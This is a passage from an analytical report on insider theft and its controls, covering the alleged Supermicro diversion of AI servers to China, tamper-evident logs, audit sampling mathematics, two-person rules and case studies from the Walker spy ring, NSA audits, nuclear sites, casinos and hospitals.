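### Substitutes on the shelf

The FBI and NRC reports describe neglect. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege a diversion that the participants designed to survive an audit.

Supermicro is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. Exporters need a US licence to send the most advanced of these to China. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people with ties to the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Everything in the account below is an allegation from the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

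Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan, then to the buyer, and on to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth reached China this way between late April and mid-May 2025. Supermicro had a compliance team to stop such sales, but the defendants and the buyer allegedly gave the team false documents that named the buyer as the final user.

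Besides reviewing documents, Supermicro's compliance team audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants had prepared for such inspections with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, while the real ones were already in China. Some of the dummies allegedly reappeared with new labels at an inspection by the US Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment dates this second staging to December 2025 and accuses Sun of making false statements to the inspecting officer.

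If the allegations are true, Supermicro's auditors inspected the goods in person, as good auditors should. But counting servers shows only that objects of the right shape, with the right labels, are in the right place. Since the replicas did not work, switching on a few servers chosen at random would have been a better test than counting all of them. The buyer also rented the warehouse, so the people under inspection controlled the site. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. The footage is now useful to prosecutors, but a camera can stop a diversion only if someone independent watches the footage in time.

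Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea does not prove the case against the others. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Liaw denies the charges, and *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that he was still awaiting trial in December. The court has moved the trial from November to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the first charges.

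The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes a new indictment that prosecutors unsealed on 8 December 2026. The indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive who allegedly used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and for customers in China.

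Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says that it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025 and that Megaspeed was never its customer. Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* that these statements do not explain how servers could have left through an intermediary.

### Keeping the record away from the holder

The most direct remedy is to give the item and its record to different people. If the storekeeper cannot edit the ledger, a theft leaves a discrepancy unless the storekeeper recruits the person who can, and asking for that help is risky. This works only if the record-keeper has an independent source of information. Supermicro's compliance team was separate from its sales staff, but the indictment alleges that the team relied on documents that the sellers and the buyer had made up.

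Organisations can also keep logs that no single person can secretly alter. In the simplest version, staff can add entries but not delete them. A second person must approve any correction, and the original entry stays visible.

A stronger version uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from text. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint. Each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone deletes entry 41, which records the arrival of a drive, entry 42 will still contain that entry's fingerprint, which won't match the entry that now comes before it.

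A person with full control of the log could hide a change by recalculating every fingerprint after it. Someone outside that person's control, such as the client or another department, therefore regularly takes a copy of the latest fingerprint, which a rewritten log will not match.

These methods protect an entry after someone has made it, but they do nothing about an entry that was false from the start or has since become out of date. Parekh's crew, for example, scanned a phone into the system accurately and then sold it, which left the entry out of date.

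Reconciliation helps because it compares entries that different people made at different stages. Suppose a field office lists 200 drives as it ships them, the receiving team scans 198, and the team at the shredder scans 195. Two drives went missing in transit and three in storage, so investigators know where to start. The comparison is worthless if the receiving team copies the sender's list, because the two will always match. A computer that arrives without its drive should raise questions even without a second list, but at the FBI's building it did not.

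A surprise count gives the holder no time to tidy up before the auditors arrive. An earlier unannounced audit of the NRC's property found errors in 38–44% of the records for items at its headquarters, and the firearms records particularly worried the investigators, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC rapped over gun accounting*. But a count doesn't fix the problems it reveals, and the 2024 evaluation suggests that the agency's record-keeping was still poor years later.

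Without such counts, problems may be discovered by accident. In October 2024, DOJ OIG (2024) warned the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration about how they handled employees' firearms awaiting destruction. Its concerns arose from an investigation of a recovered, privately made firearm.

### What a random count can find

Counting everything takes a long time, so auditors usually check a random sample. The chance that the sample exposes a theft depends on how much the thief took.

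Suppose a store should hold N items, d of them are missing, and an auditor picks n entries from the list at random and looks for each one. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The auditor could draw C(N, n) different samples. A sample that contains none of the missing items must come entirely from the N − d items that are still there, and there are C(N − d, n) of those. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance of finding at least one missing item is therefore:

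1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

An auditor who checks 300 of the 10,000 items in a store has a 3% chance of detecting a single missing item. If five are missing, the chance of overlooking all five is about 0.97⁵, or 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of detection. If 100 are missing, the chance of overlooking all of them falls below 5%.

| Items missing out of 10,000 | Chance that a random check of 300 finds at least one |
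|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

An auditor who wanted a 95% chance of catching the theft of five items would have to check about 4,500, nearly half the store. The auditor could instead repeat the small check, with a fresh sample of 300 every month. Over a year, this would have about an 84% chance of exposing the same theft, but the thief could have sold the items long before then.

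These figures assume that the auditor recognises a missing item when the sample includes one, which is less likely if the thief has left a good replica in its place. If a thief replaces 100 items with replicas and the auditor recognises a sampled replica only one time in ten, the chance of detection drops from 95% to about 26%. Inspecting each item more carefully may then improve detection more than taking a larger sample.

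The formula also depends on the list being right. An item that nobody recorded is not among the N, so no sample can include it. Wrong entries are just as damaging. In a database as inaccurate as the NRC's was in 2024, about 204 items in a sample of 300 would not be where they should be, and the auditor would have to trace every one to tell thefts from clerical mistakes.

Random sampling is good at catching bulk diversion but usually misses small thefts. That may be acceptable for office phones, or for AI chips if the worry is a buyer who wants thousands of them, but not for encryption keys or weapon parts, where losing even one can do the harm. Those items need a full count every time, although even a full count finds a loss only after the item is gone.

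## How does a second person stop a thief, and when does that fail?

Unlike a count, a second person in the room can act before the item has gone.

Under a two-person rule, a thief has to deal with a colleague who can object on the spot, report the theft that day, or tell investigators about it later. The rule can fail if the thief distracts the colleague, waits until they leave, or recruits them as an accomplice.

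Recruiting a colleague is dangerous for a thief because the colleague may refuse and report the request. Suppose one colleague in ten would go along, and half of the others would report the request. A thief who asks a colleague at random then has a 45% chance of being reported (0.9 × 0.5). Most people would probably not ask. This deterrent may be the rule's most valuable effect, but it is hard to observe because nobody records the thefts that people considered and gave up.

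A second person also protects honest staff. If a bank customer claims that something is missing from a deposit box, a witness can support the employee's account.

### What the pair needs

A two-person rule works only while both people are present. In March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit to use the toilet. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. According to Pedersen, the captain had an emergency code for the door, but Lubitz used an override meant for hijackings to disable the keypad for five minutes.

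Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, did not require anyone to take the captain's place when he left the cockpit. Canada and the United States soon required a second person in the cockpit, but the European pilots' association objected that the stand-in might be a crew member who could not fly and had passed a less stringent background check. Such a person could open the door for the captain but might not notice a wrong autopilot setting. For the same reason, two-person integrity requires partners who can recognise a wrong procedure. In late 2016 the European regulator proposed letting each airline decide, after psychological screening of its pilots. Screening is a weak substitute, since Lufthansa's own records listed Lubitz as "100 percent fit" for duty.

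The partner must also be free to refuse an order. EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed in October 1999, killing more than 200 people. In Pedersen's account, the pilot Gamil el-Batouty waited for a senior colleague to leave the cockpit, ordered a younger first officer out and put the aircraft into a dive. (Egyptian officials disputed that he crashed it deliberately.) The first officer was qualified to recognise the danger, but he had left before it began. A warehouse manager can just as easily send a clerk away to fetch a form.

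Neither person should hold both keys or know both combinations, because the second lock would then be pointless.

People should not choose their own partners either. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan, recounts how two bodyguards murdered the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in October 1984. After a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but Gandhi refused because of how it would look. At a Stanford panel, published as CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said the two guards had conspired to be put on duty together and shot her when they were alone with her.

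Someone outside the team should therefore draw up the rota and change it often. Pedersen cites an IAEA recommendation to rotate partners, which is meant to reduce complacency. Some casinos go further and pair people from separate organisations. A cashier may have to count the money with a member of the state's gaming commission, who has less reason to do the cashier a favour.

### How much does a missing partner matter?

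A simple model can compare the value of trustworthy partners with the value of partners who turn up. Let p be the chance that a person would steal, q the chance that the partner would go along, and c the share of accesses at which both are really present. At the other accesses the thief is alone, and the risk is p. When both are present, a theft needs two willing people, and the risk is pq. The average risk per access is:

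p[(1 − c) + cq]

If p is 0.01, the risk without any rule is also 0.01. The table gives the risk with the rule, for two invented values of q.

| Chance that the partner goes along (q) | Both always present (c = 1) | Both present 80% of the time (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00208 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0028 |

Skipping the two-person rule one time in five makes theft about 21 times as likely when partners are trustworthy, but only 2.8 times as likely when they are less trustworthy, because the rule was preventing less theft to begin with.

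In the 0.00208 case, 0.002 comes from accesses where someone was alone. A manager there would gain a great deal by making sure partners were present, and almost nothing by vetting them more strictly.

The formula counts only one of the two people as a possible instigator, although either might be. If anyone willing to start a theft would also join one, then with full compliance and q at 0.1, counting both raises the risk from 0.001 to 0.0019. When p and q are equal, the risk stays at 0.0001, because the only people who would join a theft are those who would have started one.

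The model's main flaw is its assumption that the thief strikes at a random moment. A real thief can wait, so the average understates the risk. If the partner is missing at one access in five, someone who handles the material ten times has an 89% chance of being alone with it at least once. Even with 99% compliance, the chance over 100 accesses is 63%. A patient thief does nothing while the partner is watching and steals at the first unattended moment. If such moments keep occurring, the chance that this employee eventually steals is close to p, as if there were no rule.

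Predictable lapses are even worse, because the thief can plan for them. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian nuclear institute where staff had to pass through two radiation monitors on the way to the vault. Every Thursday, work in the building next door set off the more sensitive monitor, so the institute switched it off for the day. All the insiders knew this, so a thief among them could have chosen a Thursday.

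### Why two checkers can miss the same mistake

The second person is also there to catch honest mistakes, such as a miscounted pallet or a wrong serial number on a destruction record. If each person misses 1% of errors and they work independently, together they will miss only one in 10,000. But people who work side by side are rarely independent. They have the same training and may be equally tired, and the second person knows that the first has already checked.

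Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann provided formulas for this in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which they wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Let N be the chance that the second person would fail if the first had no influence on them. Once the first person has failed, the second person's chance of failing under moderate dependence is:

(1 + 6N) / 7

With N at 1%, this comes to about 15%. The handbook has similar formulas for other levels of dependence. The last column below assumes that the first person also fails 1% of the time.

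| Dependence | Second person's chance of failing after the first has failed | With N = 1% | Both fail, per 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% | 15 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 51% | 51 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Under moderate dependence, even a checker who would never fail when working independently (N = 0) would miss one in seven of the first person's mistakes. Making the two checks more independent can therefore help more than training a better checker. Swain and Guttmann chose these formulas by expert judgement, so the formulas are more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting how many errors people will make in a particular storeroom.

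Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, divides related failures into those caused by another failure and those that share an external cause. Both kinds can occur when two people check the same item. The second person may not look closely after seeing a colleague's tick, or both may misread the same faded label.

At worst, the second person signs without watching, and the record then has two signatures for one check. A checker can also perform the check without paying attention. Moon, in *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability*, recalls a Russian delegation's visit to the US Navy base at Kings Bay, Georgia, in January 2001. Before entering a nuclear weapons storage site, two of the Russians swapped identity badges, and the contractor whose job was to check the photographs let both of them in. The Russians had meant to demonstrate that security still depends on people. When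 they revealed the swap, the guards drew machine guns, and the Navy never invited the delegation's organisation back to one of its nuclear weapons bases.

One remedy is to have the second person repeat the work instead of approving it. Pedersen describes an experimental system for computer administrators called ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"). Two administrators separately make the same change on copies of the system, and the change takes effect only if the results match. The designers asked test users to install a back door, a hidden way into the system, without specifying what kind. The users chose different kinds and put them in different places, so no two changes matched and ISE-T detected them all. ISE-T would not have stopped two administrators who had agreed on a back door beforehand.

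With a pallet of disk drives, the equivalent is for each person to count the drives and write down the total before seeing the other's figure.

### When the partner goes along

The evidence on how often insiders collude is mixed. In a database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies among insiders made up about 10% of the crimes. But Bunn told the CISAC panel that a Sandia study of large thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear sites found more cases with several insiders than with one.

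These findings may be compatible, because if strong controls stop most lone thieves, the thefts that succeed at the best-protected sites will tend to be conspiracies. Neither finding provides a value for q, because neither includes the partners who refused.

Many nuclear security experts seem to discount the danger of insiders working together. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan describe, most experts rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

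Outsiders can also raise q by offering bribes. *Corrupting Nuclear Security* (Donnelly, Kovchegin and colleagues, 2015) describes corruption as a likely route to theft or sabotage at a nuclear site. The researchers found that organisations typically handle corruption and employee reliability separately, which could leave gaps between the two.

A partner who wants none of the money can still help a thief by not reporting suspicious behavior. People dislike getting their friends into trouble, and their employers sometimes punish them for reporting. Bunn gave the CISAC panel an example from Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee that processes highly enriched uranium. A worker there reported that a colleague was acting strangely, and the site kept the colleague away from the uranium for a couple of weeks while it investigated. The colleague had a rare skill, so the work fell behind, and the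 boss blamed the worker who made the report. Bunn was sure that the worker would never report anyone again.

A partner who notices a theft but doesn't report it provides little more protection than an absent one, and staff can ignore even blunt warnings. Sharif Mobley, who was arrested in Yemen in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, had previously worked at five American nuclear power plants. Bunn and Sagan write that he told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his union colleagues did.

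A gang can defeat a two-person rule by threatening both partners, as happened in the Northern Bank robbery of 2004. According to Pedersen, the gang posed as police officers to get into the home of one of the two officials, the other's supervisor. Both men went to work the next day without knowing what had happened to their families.

In the model, the two people choose separately, but here a single plan put both under almost irresistible pressure. The vault needed two people to open it, so the gang took two families hostage. Bunn and Sagan cite an examination of major crimes that found such coercion frequently succeeds.

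The gang behind the Brink's-Mat robbery of 1983 needed to know whom to threaten, and an employee had identified the two guards who could open the vault. The robbers left with three tons of gold. If the company had kept those roles secret from other staff and changed them often, the insider's information would have been harder to get and would have gone out of date sooner.

Keeping the two people apart helps against some threats. Pedersen describes a consultant's advice to American credit unions that one employee should enter the branch in the morning while another watches from outside, with a phone line open between them. A robber can seize the first employee but cannot open the vault without the second, who can call the police. This would not have helped in Belfast, where the gang had control of both men before they arrived. A time lock might have helped, because it keeps a vault shut until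 a set hour even if someone has the right combination, so it still works when both employees are frightened into cooperating.

### Would a third person help?

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding more people in case one partner is absent, bribed or frightened can backfire. He was writing about the rush to hire more guards for American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, and he identified three ways extra people can make a site less safe.

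The first problem is that an added person may bring down the whole system. Sagan compared this to adding engines to an aircraft, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more. Similarly, an added guard can be a traitor. Satwant Singh, one of the two men who killed Indira Gandhi, had recently joined her guard. Bunn and Sagan report that guards were responsible for 41% of the insider thefts in one database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites.

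Extra people may also make everyone less careful, because each assumes that somebody else is watching. Sagan called this social shirking. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a mathematical paper, found that shirking can make a larger team less reliable even when cost is not a constraint.

Sagan also worried about overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a safeguard is in place. When the law required child-resistant caps on aspirin, more children were poisoned because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. In a storeroom, a manager might stop locking the inner cage because two people are always around.

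All three effects are plausible, but their size matters. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) pointed out that no public data supported any particular figure. He tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

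| Guards | Subtract 15 points per new guard (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under every assumption. A third makes security very slightly worse under Sagan's assumption and better under both of Bunn's. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not believe six guards are useless. He also noted that a very small force may not have enough people to run a two-person rule. Like Bunn, Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls.

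Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three effects in a computer simulation. Infiltration by traitors made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from infiltration. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire but left the system more vulnerable to one. The infiltration result depends on the assumption that a site's capacity to supervise its guards stays fixed however many it hires, so a site that expanded supervision along with hiring might avoid the problem.

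Russia has used a three-person rule for its nuclear weapons. Moon, who managed American assistance to the Russian programme, learned that a supervisor watched two other people carry out any operation on a warhead. The American rule required two people.

The earlier model can test whether shirking would cancel the benefit of the third person. A thief now has two companions to get past. If each is present and watching a share c of the time, and each would go along with probability q, the risk per access becomes:

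p[(1 − c) + cq]²

With p at 0.01, c at 0.8 and q at 0.1, adding a third person reduces the risk from 0.0028 to about 0.0008. Shirking would reduce c, because each companion might rely on the other to watch. But c would have to fall from 0.8 to about 0.52 for three people to be no safer than two. Because that is a large drop, this objection to three-person rules looks weak unless the teams are very badly run.

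A stronger objection is that a common cause could make both companions fail, whereas squaring the term in brackets assumes that they fail independently. If whatever corrupts or distracts one always affects the other, the risk returns to 0.0028 and the third person adds no protection. A dishonest supervisor might also use their rank to send the other two away.

At the rail stations where warheads were transferred, the Russians insisted on bulletproof glass between the train crews and the site's guards, even while the two groups exchanged custody documents. Moon was told that the glass was there to prevent collusion.

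Within each group, however, people had much in common. Officers usually spent most of their careers at one remote base, where their families lived close together. Moon saw this as a strength, because neighbours would quickly notice a stranger or odd behaviour. But it also meant the same hardship could affect everyone on a crew. In the mid-1990s, according to a Russian television report that Moon cites, officers at these sites earned no more than $70 a month.

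## What evidence shows that two-person rules work?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether a two-person rule prevents theft. The evidence consists of case histories, audits of whether organisations follow the rule, interviews with security managers, and studies of double-checking in hospitals. Only the hospital studies compare results with and without a second person, and they count mistakes, not thefts.

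The trial of ISE-T, a system that makes two computer administrators do the same work separately, comes closest to a security experiment. Its test users planted back doors because the designers asked them to, so the trial could not show whether a second person would deter someone from trying to plant one.

A proper trial of two-person rules would be hard to run because thefts of controlled hardware are rare. Suppose that 1% of storage sites have a theft each year and that a two-person rule would halve that rate. A one-year trial would need about 4,700 sites with the rule and 4,700 without it to meet the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm). If the rule prevented 90% of thefts, the trial would still need more than 1,000 sites in each group. Few governments have that many comparable sites, and none is likely to leave half of them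 without the rule for a trial.

The result could also be misleading, because a trial can count only discovered thefts, and a second person makes discovery more likely. If the rule halved the number of thefts but doubled the share discovered, the trial would show no change.

### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who worked in communications, sold cryptographic keys to the Soviet Union. With his brother, his son and a friend, he compromised Navy cryptographic systems from 1967 to 1985.

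The Navy distributed many of its keys on paper. Walker's jobs gave him custody of them, and he could be alone with them. He photographed the keys and put them back, so a count would not have shown any missing.

Laura Heath, a US Army major, wrote a thesis on how one sailor, John Walker, could do so much damage. She studied the Fleet Broadcasting System, which carried all the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009), the system's design made it effectively impossible to detect or stop a rogue insider. The Navy's audits could not have detected illicit copying "even in theory". Heath also blamed cursory and often delayed personnel investigations, access to keys for far too many people, and gaps left by dividing responsibility among several organisations.

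A second person could have prevented the copying that the audits missed, because photographing a key list takes time and is hard to explain to a colleague who knows the job. After Walker's arrest in 1985, the Navy introduced two-person integrity for its most sensitive keys. Where staff follow the rule, a custodian can no longer be alone with those keys.

This is a good argument for the rule, but it does not prove that the rule worked. Around the same time, the Defense Department cut the number of people with security clearances, and the armed forces gradually replaced paper keys with electronic ones. The Soviet Union, Walker's customer, dissolved in 1991. If thefts of keys became rarer, any of these changes could be the reason.

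We also can't be sure that thefts became rarer. Walker spied for more than 17 years before his former wife reported him to the FBI. For most of that time, anyone relying on known cases would have concluded that single custody was working well.

A second keyholder might not have refused Walker. He recruited three people, including his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy communications specialist who had his own access to keys.

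### Two-person access at the NSA

The best-documented recent attempt to introduce a two-person rule followed another insider case. Between August 2012 and May 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The NSA responded with a programme called Secure-the-Net, which by 2015 had 40 measures, including two-person access control for data centres and machine rooms.

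In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. Congress asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to check. In the resulting audit, published in August 2016 as DODIG-2016-129, the auditors examined seven measures they considered especially important, all concerning people with more access than ordinary users, such as system administrators. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University.

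| Measure | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective |
| Count of system administrators | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer staff authorised to move data on removable media | Not effective |

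The sites followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter the data centres. But the NSA had no guidance on managing keys, and the auditors saw unlocked server racks in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. They also concluded that the agency was not supervising people and equipment closely enough inside the rooms, which is the usual weakness of rules that control entry.

The agency also struggled to establish whom it had authorised. Before the programme, it did not know how many privileged users it had. It later reported reducing the number but could not document the figures before and after the claimed reduction, and the spreadsheet behind its first estimate no longer existed. The number then kept rising. The list of staff allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the Snowden leak.

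The auditors blamed the lack of an overall strategy. An NSA official told them repeatedly that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The NSA, which considered its rapid progress "a good news story", asked them to soften this passage and suggested words such as "tactical" and "reactionary". Its view is understandable for an agency in a crisis, but it had also reported partly finished measures as complete. An organisation's own statement that it has a two-person rule is therefore weak evidence that it follows one.

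In 2018, the NSA's inspector general published an unclassified report for the first time. The inspector general found that the agency had still not properly put two-person access in place for data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The finding was on a list of significant recommendations that had been open for at least six months.

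Four years later, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) for October 2021 to March 2022 still listed the fault among the significant findings from inspections. The next *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), which ran to the end of September, did too. Inspectors visit different sites, so they may have kept finding the fault in new places rather than the same racks left unlocked all that time. Even so, the NSA, a highly security-conscious organisation, had not got the rule working everywhere nine years after its director ordered it.

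Public descriptions of the problem end there. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) replaced the descriptions of open findings with a table of reference numbers. The report for October 2025 to March 2026 also lists open recommendations by number only, so it does not show whether the NSA has fixed the problem.

The 2023 report contains a small example of how two-person controls on computers can fail. A senior executive gave an assistant the passwords to a classified account so the assistant could do administrative work. If a system had required both of them to approve an action, the assistant could have supplied both approvals.

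The inspectors in these reports checked whether the two-person rule was in force and did not report whether it had prevented a theft. Their findings are relevant to how often the second person is actually present, which strongly affects theft risk in the simple model described earlier, but they do not measure that frequency.

### Insider cases at Sandia

Camp and Williams, the Sandia researchers who studied seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites, compared them with ten espionage cases from 1941 to 2001. They chose the spies with the help of counterintelligence professionals, to illustrate a range of lessons. For each case, they recorded seven things:

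- the insider's position
- the motive
- how the insider came to act
- how the insider reached the material or information
- whether colleagues reported suspicions
- which preventive and protective measures worked or failed
- how the investigation went

In the nuclear cases, access control failed in three, material accounting in two and the two-person rule in two. One of the two failures of the two-person rule, at the Doel 4 nuclear power plant in Belgium, is only assumed. Somebody there opened an emergency oil drain valve and concealed it, but investigators never identified the saboteur, so nobody knows whether that person was alone.

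The other is the case of Leonid Smirnov, who stole uranium while his colleagues were out of the room. Camp and Williams attribute his success partly to the lack of a two-person rule. His timing somewhat supports this view, since it suggests that his colleagues' presence constrained him even though nobody had told them to watch him.

Camp and Williams suggest that monitoring and a two-person rule might also have hindered one of the spies, Glenn Michael Souther. He was a naval reservist at a Top Secret facility that kept no record of when employees came and went. He worked at odd hours and looked at material that his job did not require. Camp and Williams are probably right, but they made this judgement after the event, when it is easy to see which control was missing.

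Each set of cases includes one group of insiders who worked together. In the slides for their study, Camp and Williams (2020) describe Clyde Conrad, a US Army sergeant, as the custodian of the classified documents he stole, much like Walker. Conrad also recruited vulnerable junior soldiers. If the Army had required him to work with a partner, he might have tried to recruit that person too.

The other group worked at Elektrokhimpribor, the Russian plant where colleagues excused the thefts. The production director recruited eight others. Together they diverted 5–10% of an isotope solution and topped it up with distilled water to hide the loss. Investigators became suspicious when they noticed houses and cars that the plant's salaries could not have paid for.

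At another Russian site, the director of a radioisotope factory ordered his staff to falsify customs forms so that a shipment would pass as a different isotope. Several people handled the forms, but none was free to object. Customs officials discovered the falsification when an independent measurement of the shipment's radiation did not match the paperwork.

All 17 of these cases involve an insider who acted, so they exclude thefts that a colleague's presence deterred. This is the main problem with using them to judge two-person rules.

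The nuclear cases include one clear success. Alex Maestas, a technician at Los Alamos, tried to leave with a 50-gram piece of gold contaminated with plutonium, and a radiation monitor at the exit detected it. The control that worked was a machine rather than a second person, and Maestas had already reached the exit with the gold.

### Casinos and drug makers

Casinos lose money when employees steal, and drug makers risk damage to their reputation and scrutiny from regulators, so both have a reason to find out which controls are worth paying for. For *Preventing Insider Theft*, Bunn and Glynn (2013) interviewed security managers at several American casinos and at facilities that handled a narcotic with a high street value. The sample was small, and the managers remained anonymous.

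At the casinos, a cashier and a security employee both had to agree before anyone entered the cash vault. Whenever cash or chips moved, a security employee escorted them, and the people who delivered and received them signed for the amount. At the drug factories, two workers opened the vault, weighed out the active ingredient, locked the vault and took the ingredient to the production line. They then weighed it again, so any loss on the way should have shown up as a difference in weight.

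The firms also paired people from different departments. Bunn and Glynn point out that such pairs are less likely to share a grievance against a manager, and give a similar example from Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas. As of 1995, the door of a warhead bunker there had two locks, and operations staff held the key to one and security staff the key to the other. Opening the bunker also required a specialised forklift to lift a block weighing several tons from the door.

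The argument for mixed pairs is sensible, but Bunn and Glynn did not measure whether the pairs reduced theft. The firms also used cameras, frequent counts, background checks and clothing without usable pockets, so even if thefts were rare, it would be unclear how much the second person had helped prevent them.

The popularity of the practice is also weaker evidence than it seems, because regulators shape security in both industries and may require firms to use two people. Without such a requirement, a profitable company would not normally keep paying two people to do one person's job unless it saw some benefit.

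The managers acknowledged that some thefts continued. A casino cashier could probably skim a few hundred dollars a day without anyone noticing. Dealers had palmed chips under the cameras, and at one casino a waitress was helping a dealer steal them. The surveillance staff noticed her spending too much time at one table. Drug manufacturers often put a few extra pills in each bottle, perhaps 1,005 in a bottle of 1,000, to be sure of meeting the contracted weight, so someone could take the extra five without leaving a shortfall.

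These thefts happen away from the vault, where one person usually handles the goods. That might mean that two-person rules protect the vault well, or that they lead thieves to steal elsewhere. If thieves move, counting only thefts from the vault would exaggerate the benefit. Casinos can accept some theft because preventing a small theft may cost more than the theft itself, but the owner of an encryption key cannot accept theft on those grounds.

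### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing what the first one decided. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each of the 5,140 doses they gave to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know what kind of check the nurses had made then compared the observations with the patients' records to identify errors.

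The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| What the nurses did when the hospital required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses double-checked these doses, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore found no clear benefit, though it could not rule out a moderate one. It also provides very little evidence about independent checks, since it included only 36.

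Nurses could decide for themselves whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they double-checked 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, and chance is a less likely explanation here. People may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make, or the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful to begin with.

Trials provide slightly more support for using a second nurse. Kruse and colleagues (1992) recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses on Australian wards when one nurse gave the drugs and 2.12 when two did. The error rate was 29% lower with two nurses, a difference of less than one error per 1,000 doses.

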